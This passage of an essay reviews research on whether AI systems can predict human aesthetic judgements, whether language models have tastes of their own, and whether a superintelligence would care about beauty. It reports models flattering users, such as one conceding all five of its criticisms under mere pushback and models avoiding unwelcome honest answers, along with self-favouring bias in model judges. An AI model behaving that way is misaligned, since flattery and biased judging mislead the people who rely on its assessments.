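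Conwell, Hamblin and colleagues (2024), in *Using Multimodal Deep Neural Networks to Disentangle Language from Visual Aesthetics*, tried to separate the influence of language from that of vision, using beauty ratings of the same 900 photographs. The best network trained only on images explained 75 per cent of the explainable variance in the ratings, and the CLIP networks explained between 80.5 and 87 per cent. To test words alone, the researchers had software caption each picture and gave only the caption to a language model. Readouts from the language model explained 39 per cent, and better captions and language models raised this to 60 per cent. Passing CLIP's information about the picture through a language model added almost nothing to what CLIP's image network already provided.

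The fairest comparison used networks with the same designs, trained on the same 15 million images. Training with captions instead of on images alone made no significant difference, but combining the two methods added about 7 percentage points. So language seems to help a little, while most of the predictive information is available from pictures. The results from software-written captions do not show how much words can convey about beauty, because the software writes much worse than a skilled writer.

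### Predicting one person's taste

A system needs information about an individual to predict that person's taste. Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi recruited 30 people in their twenties, 25 of them men, for *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment* (2026). Each person rated 300 photographs from 1 to 5 in half-point steps. A language model then asked them 35 questions in a text interview, including which subjects they liked and whether images ever gave them goosebumps.

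The system used the person's answers to write descriptions of features that might matter to them. A language model scored how well each description fitted each photograph, and a statistical model combined these scores with a prediction from a vision network that the researchers had adjusted to the person's ratings. The researchers kept 45 of the 300 photographs for testing.

The full system's predictions were off by 0.549 points on average, compared with 0.561 for the vision network alone. The improvement was larger for photographs that people had given the top score, where the error fell by about a fifth. Without the interviews, the system was off by 0.552 points and was no longer significantly better than the network alone. The interviews therefore helped a little, but most of the accuracy came from the photographs each person had already rated.

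People predicted one another's ratings less accurately than the system did. Each participant studied five others' ratings of 255 photographs and summaries of those people's interviews, then predicted their ratings of the remaining 45. For 22 of the 30 people, the system beat the best of the five human predictors, but the vision network alone also did so for 22. The human predictors tended to err towards their own taste.

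More surprisingly, the system's predictions were closer to people's original ratings than the ratings the same people gave the photographs more than two weeks later. Abe and colleagues ask whether AI could become a "deeper interpreter of human aesthetic sensibility than humans themselves". This result is weak evidence that it could, because the comparison disadvantages people more than it appears to.

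Suppose each rating reflects a person's settled taste plus a random fluctuation due to mood. The difference between two of her ratings then includes two fluctuations, while the error of a prediction that matched her settled taste exactly would include only one. If the fluctuations follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, two of her ratings will differ by about 0.56 points on average, while the ideal prediction will be off by about 0.40. A system can therefore be noticeably wrong about someone's taste and still predict one of her ratings more accurately than her own later rating does. Averaging several later ratings would make the comparison fairer.

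Some individual taste carries over from one kind of object to another. In *Cross domain consistency of aesthetic preference-driven social behavior*, models fitted to people's ratings of art predicted their ratings of other art with an average correlation of 0.55. When the models were fitted only to their ratings of faces, the correlation for art was 0.35.

General-purpose language models can also estimate beauty ratings without a fitted readout. In *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment*, Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026) had three models from 2024 and 2025 rate 347 photographs that people had already rated. The models' average scores were about 1.3 points higher than people's on a nine-point scale, but they rose and fell with people's scores almost one for one.

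The models predicted beauty ratings well but were much worse at matching the bodily sensations people reported. People gave higher beauty ratings to photographs that they associated with sensations in the upper abdomen. Most of the models' answers did not show this link, and they tended to associate beauty with less sensation in the hands and feet. Since a language model has no body, its answers are at best predictions of what people would report.

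### Judging human faces

Predictions about faces need more care, because errors affect the people being judged. *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder* (Grandas, Cely-Acosta and colleagues, 2026) reports that several dozen apps and websites now offer to rate users' looks, some with more than 7 million downloads.

Developers usually start with a network that recognises objects and adjust it until its output matches human ratings of faces. Hamel and Busch (2025), in *Analysis of Bias in Deep Learning Facial Beauty Regressors*, did this separately with two public collections. SCUT-FBP5500 contains 4,000 Asian and 1,500 Caucasian faces, and each face's score is the average of ratings from 60 volunteers. MEBeauty has 2,550 faces from six ethnic groups, rated by about 300 people of varied backgrounds. Each network's average squared error was two to three times as large on the other collection as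 on new faces from its own. Both networks had learned something about attractiveness along with patterns specific to their own collection and its raters.

Hamel and Busch then tested both networks on almost 85,000 faces from FairFace, a collection designed to balance ethnic groups. On a scale from 0 to 1, the SCUT network's average scores ranged from 0.455 for Southeast Asian faces to 0.500 for Middle Eastern faces. The MEBeauty network's ranged from 0.525 for Black faces to 0.563 for East Asian faces. Nearly every difference between groups was statistically significant, but with so many faces even tiny differences would be. The difference between the two networks' rankings is more informative, because it suggests that the rankings came from the training data.

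FairFace has no human beauty ratings, so this test could not show how far the networks departed from human opinion. MEBeauty has such ratings, and on average the SCUT network scored Middle Eastern faces 0.07 higher than the human raters did and Asian and Indian faces 0.02 lower. This comparison assumes the human ratings are correct, so if the raters were prejudiced, a network could match them perfectly only by reproducing their prejudice.

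Grandas and colleagues, who work for a company that sells beauty advice, compared four general-purpose models (GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.20) with 2,513 people who had rated 102 faces from 1 to 7. Three of the models ranked the faces much as people did on average, with correlations of about 0.75, while Grok reached 0.58. A typical person's ratings correlated with everyone else's at 0.59. But all four models gave higher scores than people did. People gave the faces an average of 3.0, and the models' averages ranged from 4.4 for GPT to 5.2 for Grok.

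The models' ratings also differed less by sex. After allowing for age and ethnicity, people rated men's faces 0.65 points below women's, but the models' gap was only about 0.1 to 0.2 points. Relative to white faces, all four models rated Black faces 0.34 to 0.44 points more favourably than people did. Age had almost the same effect on the models' ratings as on people's, lowering scores by roughly 0.04 points per year. The models used a narrower part of the scale than people did, but that alone cannot explain the smaller gap between the sexes, because it should have weakened the effect of age too. The gap may be smaller because developers trained the models to avoid some kinds of unequal treatment. It makes the models less accurate predictors of these raters, but might also make them fairer.

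*Beauty and the Bias* (Gulati, D'Incà and colleagues, 2025) found that AI models were more likely to attribute qualities such as intelligence and confidence to attractive people in 94.8 per cent of the relevant scenarios. Psychologists call this the halo effect, and people show it too.

### Music

For music, the study most like Conwell's is *Can pre-trained Deep Learning models predict groove ratings?* by Marmoret, Farrugia and Stupacher (2026). They fitted linear readouts from seven audio networks to ratings of 148 songs. The best network explained 59 per cent of the variance in how much listeners wanted to dance to a song, but only 35 per cent of the variance in how much they liked listening to it. These figures are not adjusted for a noise ceiling, so they are not directly comparable with those for pictures. Sixteen standard measurements of the sound, such as the clarity of the beat, explained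 almost none of the variance.

The network may have succeeded partly by recognising genres. When the researchers separated the instruments, the drums and bass were less useful for predicting groove, the pleasurable urge to move, than the instruments that carry melody and harmony. Those instruments distinguish funk, which had the highest groove ratings, from rock and pop. A system that predicts high scores for funk can do well without detecting what makes one funk song better than another.

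Expert opinion looks easier to predict at first. For *SongEval* (2025), Yao, Ma and colleagues collected ratings of 2,399 songs, nearly all AI-generated, from 16 people with formal musical training. They state that the ratings represent expert consensus, not personal taste. Their best system's predictions of overall musicality correlated at 0.92 with the experts' ratings for songs outside its training data.

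A public competition the following year used the same type of system as its starting point, and included songs from music generators that were absent from the training data. The system scored only 0.63 and the winning system scored 0.70, as Ma, Xia and colleagues (2026) report in *The ICASSP 2026 Automatic Song Aesthetics Evaluation Challenge*. Competitors' systems were especially poor at identifying the best songs and often scored them too low, so they were better at telling competent songs from bad ones than at recognising excellent ones.

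*Do Music Generative Models Understand Musical Qualities?* (2026) describes a different method, which uses the internal workings of a network that generates music. One simple measure is the network's average error in predicting each small piece of a recording. This average, which is close to the code length in Schmidhuber's theory, predicted human ratings less well than methods that tracked how the network's predictions and internal activity changed over time. Those methods also predicted ratings better than software designed to score the aesthetics of audio. If listeners care about when a tune surprises them, a single number for the whole tune will miss much of what they enjoy.

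### What perfect prediction would establish

Suppose a system could predict without error how anyone would rate any picture, face or song. On a dispositional theory, we could use it to learn what is beautiful, provided that it predicted the responses of the right people under the right conditions. The volunteers in these studies scored dozens or hundreds of images, often quickly, and few of them had the practice that Hume required. If beauty is what would please Hume's critics, we could not learn what is beautiful just by predicting the volunteers' scores perfectly.

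If a system could predict what ideal critics would feel after long study, it would know every fact about beauty that a dispositional theory recognises. That would not make it an ideal critic, and its predictions could not settle who the ideal critics are. They also could not settle what merits enjoyment, which is what matters to a fittingness theorist.

If beauty is mind-independent, predicting people's ratings perfectly would establish even less, because the predictions would reproduce any mistakes people made. A less accurate predictor might happen to rank some pictures correctly where people rank them wrongly, but nobody could discover this by comparing its scores with human ratings. Realists therefore need an independent reason to think that people's ratings reflect how beautiful things are.

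Rusnak (2025), in *Representing Beauty*, reports that networks trained on different data represent beautiful images more similarly than they represent unattractive ones, and infers that the form of beautiful images has a basis beyond socially constructed values. This would be stronger evidence for realism if the networks had learned independently of human taste. But people choose what to photograph and share, and they probably choose beautiful subjects more often, so different networks may represent such subjects similarly because they were all trained on many examples of them. Even if beautiful images share a structure that any network would find, a response-dependence theorist can say that the structure is beautiful because it pleases suitable judges.

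## Whether AI systems have tastes of their own

A readout fitted to people's ratings applies those people's preferences. A general-purpose language model can answer which of two pictures is more beautiful without such fitting, but its answer may still be a prediction of what people would say or an accident of the question's wording.

To count as the system's own taste, its verdicts should stay the same when the wording, the order of the options or what the user seems to want to hear changes. Its choices between pairs should be consistent with one another. Its preferences should affect what it does when it is free to choose, and extend to things it has not encountered before. Its verdicts should also sometimes differ from the average rater's, because otherwise accurate prediction of the average would explain them equally well.

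People don't pass these tests perfectly either. Abe and colleagues found that people's ratings of the same photographs drift within weeks. In *Visual Aesthetic Benchmark*, eight experts scored images one at a time and also compared them directly, and the rankings implied by their scores were a poor match for their own comparisons. Stability alone is also weak evidence of taste, since Birkhoff's formula always gives a vase the same score and nobody thinks the formula has tastes.

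### Small preferences and the wording of the question

In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to choose between two numbers, two first names or two invented city names. For each kind of item, they made 200 pairs, showed every pair in both orders and asked the question in 50 slightly different ways, for a total of 20,000 comparisons.

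The models clearly preferred larger numbers, choosing the larger one 70 to 79 per cent of the time, and tended to prefer first names that began with a vowel. Most also preferred invented city names that began with a vowel, so this preference extended to new cases. The preference in the paper's title, for soft sounds like those in "bouba" over hard ones like those in "kiki", was weaker. The softer first name won 53 to 62 per cent of the time, but it also won 58 per cent of the time in one of the three random rankings that the researchers made for comparison.

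Some of these preferences seem to come from people. The models favoured names common among babies born in 2020 and avoided names common in 1960, so they may have picked up the tastes of recent American parents.

The models' choices also depended on how the question was presented. When choosing between first names, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the one listed first 82 per cent of the time, while the other four models did so 51 to 57 per cent of the time. Rewording the question strengthened, weakened or reversed some preferences. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash which item it would "put first", it usually gave the one that came first in the alphabet, which is a reasonable reading of the question. But a plain request to identify the preferred option also gave unusual results, and nobody knows why. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports similar shifts in models' answers to surveys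 about values when only the order or format of the answer options changed.

These results may make models' preferences look less stable than they are. Blumer and colleagues mostly used smaller, cheaper models, and few people have firm views about whether 412 is nicer than 388. A model whose preferences about numbers are unstable could still have stable preferences about paintings.

### Whether the choices fit together

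If someone prefers a first painting to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first, her choices form a cycle, and no ranking can describe them. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, counted such cycles in 20 models. Each model chose between two questions, mostly from Quora, and then answered its choice. More capable models tended to produce fewer cycles (a correlation of −0.67). The trend weakened but remained when the researchers left out models that strongly favoured one position on the page.

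A model can have cyclic preferences without choosing at random. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that one model can contain several rankings. Suppose a model ranks three paintings A, B, C a third of the time, B, C, A another third, and C, A, B the rest. It will then choose A over B, B over C and C over A two times out of three, which is a cycle even though each ranking is consistent. A person might likewise judge by colour on one day and by subject on another. If the context determines which ranking a model uses, it may make more sense to ask about the model's taste in that context than about its taste in general. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) describes a continuing dispute over whether models have stable preferences or only ones that depend on the setting.

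### Songs and music videos

Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Machine Taste*, tested models on something closer to art. They collected 373 songs and 278 official music videos by 14 K-pop girl groups, including Blackpink and Twice. They gave audio models pairs of songs by the same group, and vision models pairs of videos without the sound. Each model had to choose the better of the two, with every pair presented five times in each order, and the researchers turned its choices into a ranking.

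To measure agreement they used Kendall's coefficient of concordance, *W*. Suppose *m* judges each rank *n* songs, and we add up the ranks that each song receives. If the judges agree, the favourite has a very low total and the least popular song a very high one. If they rank at random, the totals are closer together. *W* compares the actual spread of the totals with the largest possible spread:

*W* = 12*S* ÷ (*m*²(*n*³ − *n*))

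Here *S* is the sum of the squared differences between the totals and their average. For example, if one judge ranks three songs 1, 2, 3, a second ranks them 1, 3, 2 and a third ranks them 2, 1, 3, the songs' totals are 4, 6 and 8, so *S* is 8 and *W* is 96 ÷ 216, or 0.44. If the judges' rankings were identical, *W* would be 1.

*W* is hard to compare between panels of different sizes, because random rankings by *m* judges give an average *W* of 1/*m*, which is higher for smaller panels. The formula (*mW* − 1) ÷ (*m* − 1) corrects for this by converting *W* into the average correlation between pairs of judges.

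| Judges | *W* across the 14 groups | *W* expected by chance | Average correlation between two judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 audio configurations | 0.137 to 0.427 | 0.167 | −0.04 to 0.31 |
| 28 vision configurations | 0.470 to 0.769 | 0.036 | 0.45 to 0.76 |

The vision models therefore agreed much more than the audio models, and the raw values of *W* understate the difference. For three of the 14 groups, the audio models' agreement was not significantly better than chance. One audio model ranked aespa's "Hold On Tight" second among 30 songs, and two others ranked it last. Even two versions of the same model, one of which writes out its reasoning before it answers, produced unrelated rankings (an average correlation of −0.09).

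The audio models' rankings of songs were also almost unrelated to the vision models' rankings of the videos, with an average correlation of 0.06. A good song can have a dull video, so this is not a failure of taste. The low correlation also helps to rule out the explanation that both kinds of model recognised the famous songs and ranked them by fame, because their rankings should then have matched.

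The vision models might agree because they detect the same features in the videos, or because they learned the same opinions from overlapping collections of training images and captions. Any network that is accurate enough may detect that one video has more elaborate sets and smoother camera work than another. The instructions encouraged this by telling every model to consider choreography, camera work, styling and editing.

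Some of the agreement probably comes from training or design. The 28 configurations belonged to only five model families, and many were the same model in a different size or with written reasoning switched on. Agreement was especially strong within families. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 models score image captions. The models tended to favour their own captions and, in some families, those of related models, possibly because their developers had reused components and training material.

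The agreement between model families is harder to explain, because it could come from shared perception or shared training. The difference between sound and vision is also ambiguous, because audio models may perceive songs less accurately or may have been trained on fewer opinions about how songs sound. Researchers could test this better by training networks on separate collections of data and then showing them videos made after the training.

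The models' agreement doesn't show whether their tastes are their own. People agree about faces and still have tastes of their own, but 28 good forecasts of the same audience's preferences would also agree. The study had no human judges for comparison. The vision models' rankings correlated with early YouTube views for the three groups that Wang, Pan and colleagues checked, but only the correlation for aespa (0.66, from 19 videos) remained significant after they corrected for multiple tests.

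Stable disagreement would be more revealing. Leder's group used a second round of ratings to separate private taste from inconsistency, and the same method would work for models. If a model kept placing "Hold On Tight" second when researchers reworded the question, that would look like a private taste. The K-pop study used only one set of instructions for songs and one for videos, so it can't show whether a model's rankings would survive rewording. Those instructions also told each model that it was an experienced critic and a devoted fan of the group, so the rankings may partly reflect how a model imitates a fan.

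### What a report of a bodily sensation can mean

Abe and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, leading models in mid-2025, about beauty and bodily sensations. The models' beauty ratings closely followed people's average ratings but were higher. A typical person's ratings were closer to the models' than to another individual's, and closest to the human average. A fairly good forecast of the average would produce the same pattern, so these ratings are weak evidence that the models have tastes of their own.

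The models mostly linked beauty to the same emotions as people did. Both gave higher beauty ratings to photographs they associated with more joy and admiration and less disgust. But the models' beauty ratings also rose strongly with awe, while people's did not. Abe and colleagues suggest that people associate awe partly with fear, whereas the models may follow writers on aesthetics, who often connect awe with beauty. If so, the models learned aesthetic theory better than they learned how people respond to photographs.

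The models' answers about the body matched people's much less well. They mostly linked beauty to less sensation in the hands and feet. The method may explain part of the difference, because people clicked on a picture of a body to show where they felt something, while the models gave a number for each of seven body parts. The models also differed from one another, and Gemini's answers linked beauty to less sensation everywhere except the head.

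A language model has no hands or abdomen, so if its number is a literal report of sensation, the only accurate answer is zero. The number could instead be a forecast of what people would feel, though a poor one. It might also come from associations between words, such as beauty with calm and calm with stillness.

A more interesting possibility is that the model has an internal state it can describe only in human vocabulary. The results of the photograph study don't require such a state, but researchers could test for one as Sofroniew's group tested emotion concepts, by altering the state and checking whether both the model's reports and its choices change.

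Training makes all such reports harder to interpret. Abe and colleagues point out that Anthropic's published principles for training Claude favoured answers that did not imply having a body, feelings or preferences. A model's denial that it has taste may therefore be as weak a piece of evidence as its claim to have it.

### A taste for machine-made work

A preference that people do not share would be better evidence of a distinctive taste. In a 2025 study by Laurito and colleagues, five models were shown products, scientific papers and films, each with two descriptions, one written by a person and the other by a model, and chose between them. The models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77 to 95 per cent of the time, depending on the model, while people chose them 36 per cent of the time.

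Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the results to see whether each model liked its own writing best. The average advantage for a model's own text was 1.9 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero, though the analysis would probably have detected an advantage of five points. So the models shared a liking for machine prose in general. The order of the descriptions also decided a median of 40 per cent of the choices in the runs that recorded it.

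Product descriptions exist to sell things, so fiction is a better test of taste. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, collected 100 stories by people and 100 by models, and removed all authorship information. Human raters found little difference in quality. A language model gave every machine-written story a perfect 5 for creativity, and the human stories an average of 4.90. Its ratings of how surprising the human stories were barely correlated with people's ratings.

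The same model gave higher scores to stories it could predict easily, even when it was scoring originality. Ease of prediction corresponds to a short code in Schmidhuber's theory, so its preference for them may be a taste that comes from how the model processes text. But machine-written stories may be easier to predict, and some other feature of them could explain the higher scores. The human raters also slightly preferred predictable stories.

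Models do not always favour machine prose. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) took 30 passages in which the French writer Raymond Queneau retells a single anecdote, each in a different style, and had GPT-4 write a version of each. They asked 556 people and 13 models which version fitted the style better.

| Label on the passages | People chose the AI version | Models chose the AI version |
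|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Reversed | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Without labels, the models had no preference for machine writing. Labels moved the models' choices by 34.3 percentage points and people's by 13.7, so the models were less able than people to judge the passages independently of who had supposedly written them. The models had probably learned this prejudice against machine writing from people.

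When AI systems do prefer machine prose, some human readers share that preference. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared 516 college-educated readers with 28 readers who had trained in creative writing programmes. When models wrote from instructions and examples, the general readers preferred the machine's writing for its quality, while the trained readers strongly preferred the human writing. Developers often refine models with ratings from people who are not literary critics, so the models may have learned a popular taste instead of forming a new one.

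The evidence on faces supports the same conclusion. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) reports that automated raters scored AI-generated faces above photographs of real people. But human raters did too, for all 23 image generators with enough rated images, and for several recent generators the gap was larger among human raters than among automated ones.

### What models do when nobody directs them

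Taste should affect what a system makes or looks at when it has a choice. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues told 20 models that they had free time and could write about anything. Another model labelled 336 of the 400 resulting essays "contemplative". Memory and attention were the most common subjects, and silence and imperfection also came up often.

The researchers then used software to write contemplative questions that would call for essays of this kind. In forced choices, nearly all the models preferred answering these questions to answering ordinary ones from Quora, often by a wide margin. The preference therefore seems to hold across settings. However, members of the public had written the Quora questions, and the models also preferred well-written questions, so they may have been responding partly to the prose.

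The models' free choices differed more once they had a web browser and could run programs. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, such as the Mandelbrot set, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. The Mandelbrot set would fit Schmidhuber's theory, because a very short program generates its endless detail. But it is also a popular exercise in programming tutorials, and a model could have learned to draw it from them.

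Wang, Lobanova and colleagues describe many of the preferences they found as emergent, because developers had no obvious reason to train them. For example, models were more likely to choose the shorter of two tasks when the work was tedious, such as sorting words, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. But models may have learned this preference from human writing, since people also complain about tedious work. The researchers could not test the models as they were before post-training, so they could not tell where the preference began.

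In other experiments, models also differ consistently. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) reports that agents running GPT-5 and o3 set themselves projects in all six runs, while those running Claude Opus turned to philosophy in all three. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, gave models minimal prompts that suggested no topic. More than half of GPT-OSS's output was programming or mathematics, whereas Llama's most frequent subject was literature. Some of the text broke down into repetition, and Llama sometimes printed links to personal social media accounts, which looks more like leftover training data than a choice of subject.

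Choices that require giving something up are better evidence. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, let Claude models explore a virtual building with four rooms of letters. One room had letters about topics the model had said it liked, and the others had coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism. The researchers later attached costs and rewards to the rooms. The models generally went where their stated preferences suggested they would, though the match was closer for some models and conditions than for others. In a separate questionnaire about wellbeing, rewording that kept the meaning the same changed the models' answers.

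Very little of the evidence about AI preferences concerns beauty directly. *Task Preferences*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists inventing fictional worlds among that model's favourite tasks, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* describes a model that likes creative and narrative tasks more than Claude Opus 4.8 did. Liking these tasks doesn't show taste, because somebody can enjoy writing stories without being able to tell good ones from bad.

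Hintze and colleagues had an image generator draw a picture, another system describe it, and the generator draw a new picture from the description, over and over. According to Fortune's *Visual elevator music* (2026), the pictures soon converged on a few familiar themes, including grand buildings and pastoral landscapes, whatever the starting prompt. Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them* reports the same drift with four generators and four describing models. Hintze thinks the drift mainly reflects what people take pictures of. Developers may have added to it by selecting attractive images for training. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) describes one automatic scorer that selected a collection of about 1.2 billion images. Neither system in the loop had to choose a picture it liked, so the results show which images are common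 and easy to describe, not which ones a system prefers.

Extending a taste to new kinds of work is also difficult. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) found that models were much better at predicting which piece of writing people would prefer in some genres than in others, and concluded that the models rely on narrow rules that work for one genre only. The test counted every departure from human preference as an error, so a model with an unusual but consistent taste would also have scored badly. To detect such a taste, researchers would have to check whether the model's verdicts on poems predict its verdicts on film scripts.

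### Whether taste requires rejection

In a November 2026 essay in his newsletter, The Algorithmic Bridge, Alberto Romero argues that AI will never develop good taste. He thinks taste consists much more in what a person rejects than in what she admires. For example, Tolstoy found Shakespeare repulsive and tedious, and Vladimir Nabokov dismissed Faulkner and Hemingway. Commercial assistants have to please as many people as possible, so they cannot risk rejecting what their users love. Romero reports that he showed the essay to Claude Fable 5.2, which found five flaws in it and then conceded all five when he pushed back.

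Rejection is a doubtful definition of taste. A critic who hated everything would reject more than Nabokov did but would be useless. Hume would have asked whether Tolstoy's dislike of Shakespeare was a prejudice. A viewer can also rank paintings consistently and perceptively while enjoying most of them. In *LLMs don't have Taste Buds*, the artist Moussa (2026) describes nearly the opposite of Romero's account. He judges things by the joy they bring him and finds his taste, which he developed by making things and living, hard to put into words.

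Romero is more convincing when he argues that a judgement of taste should withstand pressure. This is close to what Kant meant by the autonomy of taste. A model that praises spring to one user and autumn to another prefers neither. But Kant's young poet was right to change his mind once his judgement had matured, and Fable 5.2 would have been right to withdraw any criticism that Romero had refuted. Romero says that he used both arguments and "vibes", so his anecdote doesn't separate their effects. An experiment could do so by giving a model a good reason to change its verdict in some conversations and simply disagreeing with it in others. A model with taste should change its mind much more often when it is given a good reason.

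Wang, Lobanova and colleagues found that models strongly avoided obscene questions and also avoided questions whose honest answer the user would not want to hear. The researchers estimated that a model would choose a question of the second kind over a similar one without that drawback only about one time in seven. This supports Romero's suspicion, since someone who asks whether her poem is any good may be asking this kind of question.

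Romero's argument supports a claim about how companies train their products. He says that AI is "not intrinsically incapable" of discernment and blames commercial incentives. One of his readers replied that he had explained how to build an AI with taste, and the reader is right that the argument doesn't show AI could never have it. Romero's economic reasoning is also questionable, because people already pay for critics who disagree with them, and a company could offer a severe critic as an option without making every assistant severe.

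Developers can also change how firmly a model keeps to its positions. *Model Welfare*, from the same summary of Anthropic's system card, reports that Claude Mythos Preview was more resistant to nudging. In *Section 7*, the model describes itself as opinionated and less inclined to flatter than earlier models. A model's description of itself is weak evidence, and Romero's experience with the later Fable 5.2 suggests that the problem remains.

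To have tastes of its own, a model would need opinions that did not simply come from its developers, as well as the ability to keep them when challenged. If its developers trained it to despise Thomas Kinkade's paintings of cottages and never change its mind, it would be consistently expressing their taste.

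## Whether an advanced AI would care about beauty

Developers could train a model to despise Thomas Kinkade's paintings of cottages, but some people hope and expect that an advanced AI will care about beauty without being taught to, as a result of its intelligence.

Zsolt Tanko's *ASI motives and the ontonormative goods* (2026), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, is a recent defence of this idea. Tanko is replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at almost every mental task, would have motives alien to human beings. Tanko thinks that it would have to share three basic human values: the true, the beautiful and the good. For beauty, the hopeful argument runs roughly like this:

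1. Beauty is objective, or else a sense of beauty is useful to any intelligent agent.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent will therefore recognise beauty.
3. It will value what it recognises as beautiful.
4. So a sufficiently advanced AI will value beauty.

Tanko does not claim that such an AI would treat people well, but others hope it would. According to Newsio's *Elon Musk lists his three most important ingredients for AI* (2025), Musk named truth, beauty and curiosity, and suggested that an AI should find it more interesting to see humanity continue.

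### Is a sense of beauty useful to every mind?

Even if beauty is objective, an advanced AI might not care about it. According to Evers's non-naturalism, beauty causes nothing, so an AI could predict and control everything around it without ever noticing which things were beautiful.

Tanko instead argues that beauty is useful. On this account, beautiful ideas tend to be simple, easy to represent and widely applicable, so a mind that wants to understand the universe can use beauty as a guide in any field. This has some merit, since mathematicians often follow elegance towards results they cannot yet prove, but elegance also misleads. In 1596 Johannes Kepler explained the distances between the planets with a beautiful but incorrect scheme that nested the five regular solids inside one another. A mind that could test its ideas much faster than Kepler would have less need of beauty as a guide.

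Usefulness also accounts for only part of beauty. It might give an AI a taste for short proofs and well-made tools, but it is hard to see how delight in a tidal marsh would help anyone describe the world more simply. One reader of the post objected that an AI might find more beauty in spirals than in human beings. Tanko replied that what could satisfy a superintelligence is not arbitrary and would largely accord with human values, but gave no reason why an AI could not prefer spirals.

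Tanko also sees early signs of convergence in human history, because people whose basic needs are met have become more concerned about animals and the environment. But those people already cared about some animals and places, and their concern grew when they had more to spare. The trend is therefore little evidence of how a mind that does not care would start to.

The second premise is easier to accept, at least if "recognise" means knowing what people find beautiful. Even Yudkowsky and Soares accept something like it. In *Orthogonality*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that a superintelligence could ace an ethics exam and predict exactly which jokes a person would find funny, yet might not care. They defend the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's intelligence and its ultimate goals can vary independently. If one mind can work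 out how to make tiny titanium cubes because someone will pay for them, another could do the same calculations and make the cubes just because it wants them.

The ability to tell which valleys people will find beautiful could likewise help a painter, a travel agent or a mining company that wants to avoid protests. So the argument depends mostly on the third premise.

### Knowing and being moved

Philosophers have long argued about a similar step in ethics. *Aesthetic Judgements and Motivation* (Archer, 2017) describes an example by the philosopher Michael Smith. Jane tells Jill that they both ought to give money to famine relief, but when a charity worker calls to collect donations, Jane refuses to give anything. Internalists think her refusal is puzzling because there is a necessary connection between judging that one ought to do something and being motivated to do it, at least for rational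 people. Externalists deny this and think there could be an amoralist, someone who sincerely judges that an act is right but doesn't care.

Archer gives parallel cases about taste. Alex says that Wagner's *Ring* cycle has very great aesthetic value, but whenever a Wagner opera is on in his town, he goes to see the latest blockbuster instead. Rowena says that mayonnaise tastes bad, but she regularly puts it on her chips. Both seem odd, though Rowena seems odder than Alex.

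However, the aesthetic connection looks looser than the moral one. Alex might simply be tired of opera, whereas tiredness would not excuse Jane. Archer answers that the comparison is mismatched, because Jane judged that giving was a duty, while Alex judged only that the operas were good. A volunteer who has worked in a soup kitchen for ten years can also think the work is good but not want to do any more of it, and nobody would call her irrational.

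Harold, in *Defending Aesthetic Internalism*, discusses a harder case invented by King. A painter knows that a cloying cottage spoils his landscape but leaves it in because the picture will sell, and the flaw does not bother him at all. King thinks that such people exist, and that liking something motivates people but judging it good does not. Harold looks up ticket prices whenever someone stages the musical *Sweeney Todd* nearby, but King would say that is because he likes the show, not because he judges it excellent.

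Harold accepts that the painter's judgement is sincere and that it does not motivate the painter. But he argues that what he calls wholehearted judgements, which a person commits to and gives authority, do motivate. The paper's abstract lists motivation, along with stability and attention, among the marks of a wholehearted judgement. This makes his claim harder to refute but less informative, since a judgement that did not motivate someone would not count as wholehearted.

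Both sides of this dispute pose a problem for the hopeful argument, because neither implies that knowing more would by itself make an AI care about beauty. If King is right, a superintelligence could correctly judge that a valley is beautiful and then quarry it without hesitation, so the third premise is false. If internalists are right, an AI that was indifferent to the valley would not really have judged it beautiful. The third premise would then survive, but the second would be in doubt, because the AI could know every fact about the valley, including what every person would say about it, without making the judgement.

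A defender might argue that rational agents are always moved by what they judge beautiful, so a rational superintelligence would be too. But this assumes that the superintelligence judges things beautiful at all. Even if it does, the motivation might be slight, leaving the AI a little reluctant to quarry the valley but not reluctant enough to stop. Harold also doubts that failing to care about beauty is irrational in the way that failing to care about one's duty might be.

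Some Kantian views further weaken the link between finding something beautiful and being motivated to protect it. *Motivational Internalism and Disinterestedness* (2024) examines an argument that judging something beautiful requires having no motivation to act. If that were right, finding the cliffs beautiful would not by itself lead even a human to protect them.

### Doing the work without the feeling

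Yudkowsky and Soares raise a different objection in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, another part of the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They list the argument from beauty among the hopes they reject. They don't dispute that a sense of beauty is useful to people, but they argue that people should distinguish what it accomplishes from the human way of accomplishing it.

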